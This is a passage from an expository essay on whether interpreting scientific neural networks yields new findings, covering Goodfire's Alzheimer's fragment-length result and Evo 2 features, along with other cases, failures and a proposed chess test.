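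Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on methylation, the chemical marks that earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's. Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the model. To see which mattered, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each of its features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed fragment length. Cancer researchers already use fragment length in blood tests, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's.

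Goodfire then tested the idea without Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome and kept 11 of the resulting 2,478 numbers. It fitted a simple formula to the original 81 people, then tested it on 25 people from a separate study. The score below is the chance that the formula ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing gives 0.5.

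| What the formula uses | Score on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length narrowly passed this test on new people. The lower end of its interval is close to chance, and the interval overlaps widely with the one for methylation. The combined formula scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which Goodfire takes as a sign that it may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a formula that had partly learned quirks of the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on people with Parkinson's. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected instead of the disease, and that only laboratory work could establish a biological mechanism. Larger trials were under way when it published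 the results.

Other cases meet one condition or neither. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes a sparse autoencoder for Evo 2, a model of DNA from across the tree of life, and compares many of the autoencoder's features with established biological concepts. One feature responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. Biologists have long known about prophages, so this was a rediscovery. *LAMBDA*, a separate benchmark, tested the feature on other genomes. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some but responded to unrelated DNA in others. It averaged 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for an ordinary classifier built on Evo 2.

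In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) built small networks that predict how individual neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to images. They examined one that detects dots and formed a hypothesis about how the real neurons are wired. An experiment could test this hypothesis, but the networks alone do not confirm it.

There are also clear failures. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) found that attention weights in models of gene activity mainly reflect which genes are active together, although they had seemed to show which genes regulate others. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, cite a model that predicted planetary orbits accurately even though probes found no sign of Newton's laws inside it. They conclude that interpretability explains the model,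 not the world. *AI for Biologists* (2026) similarly says that for most models in its field, "it remains unknown whether a correct prediction reflects real biology".

So far, no finding drawn from a network appears to have been both new to experts and firmly confirmed. The Alzheimer's result is promising, but it is based on 25 people.

An explanation is much easier to confirm in chess, because an experimenter can move one pawn, leave everything else in place and get an engine's evaluation within seconds, then repeat this on thousands of boards. Nobody can change the length of a patient's DNA fragments and wait to see whether the disease appears, so Goodfire needs more patients, and each new group differs in age, diagnosis and how samples were handled.

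Goodfire, however, turned its finding into a formula that works without the network, a step missing from the AlphaZero study. Researchers could try the same with a chess concept by adding it as a term to a conventional evaluation formula, such as Stockfish 8's, and playing several thousand games with and without it. If the added term made the program stronger, the concept as written would contain chess knowledge that the old formula lacked, even if AlphaZero had never used it.
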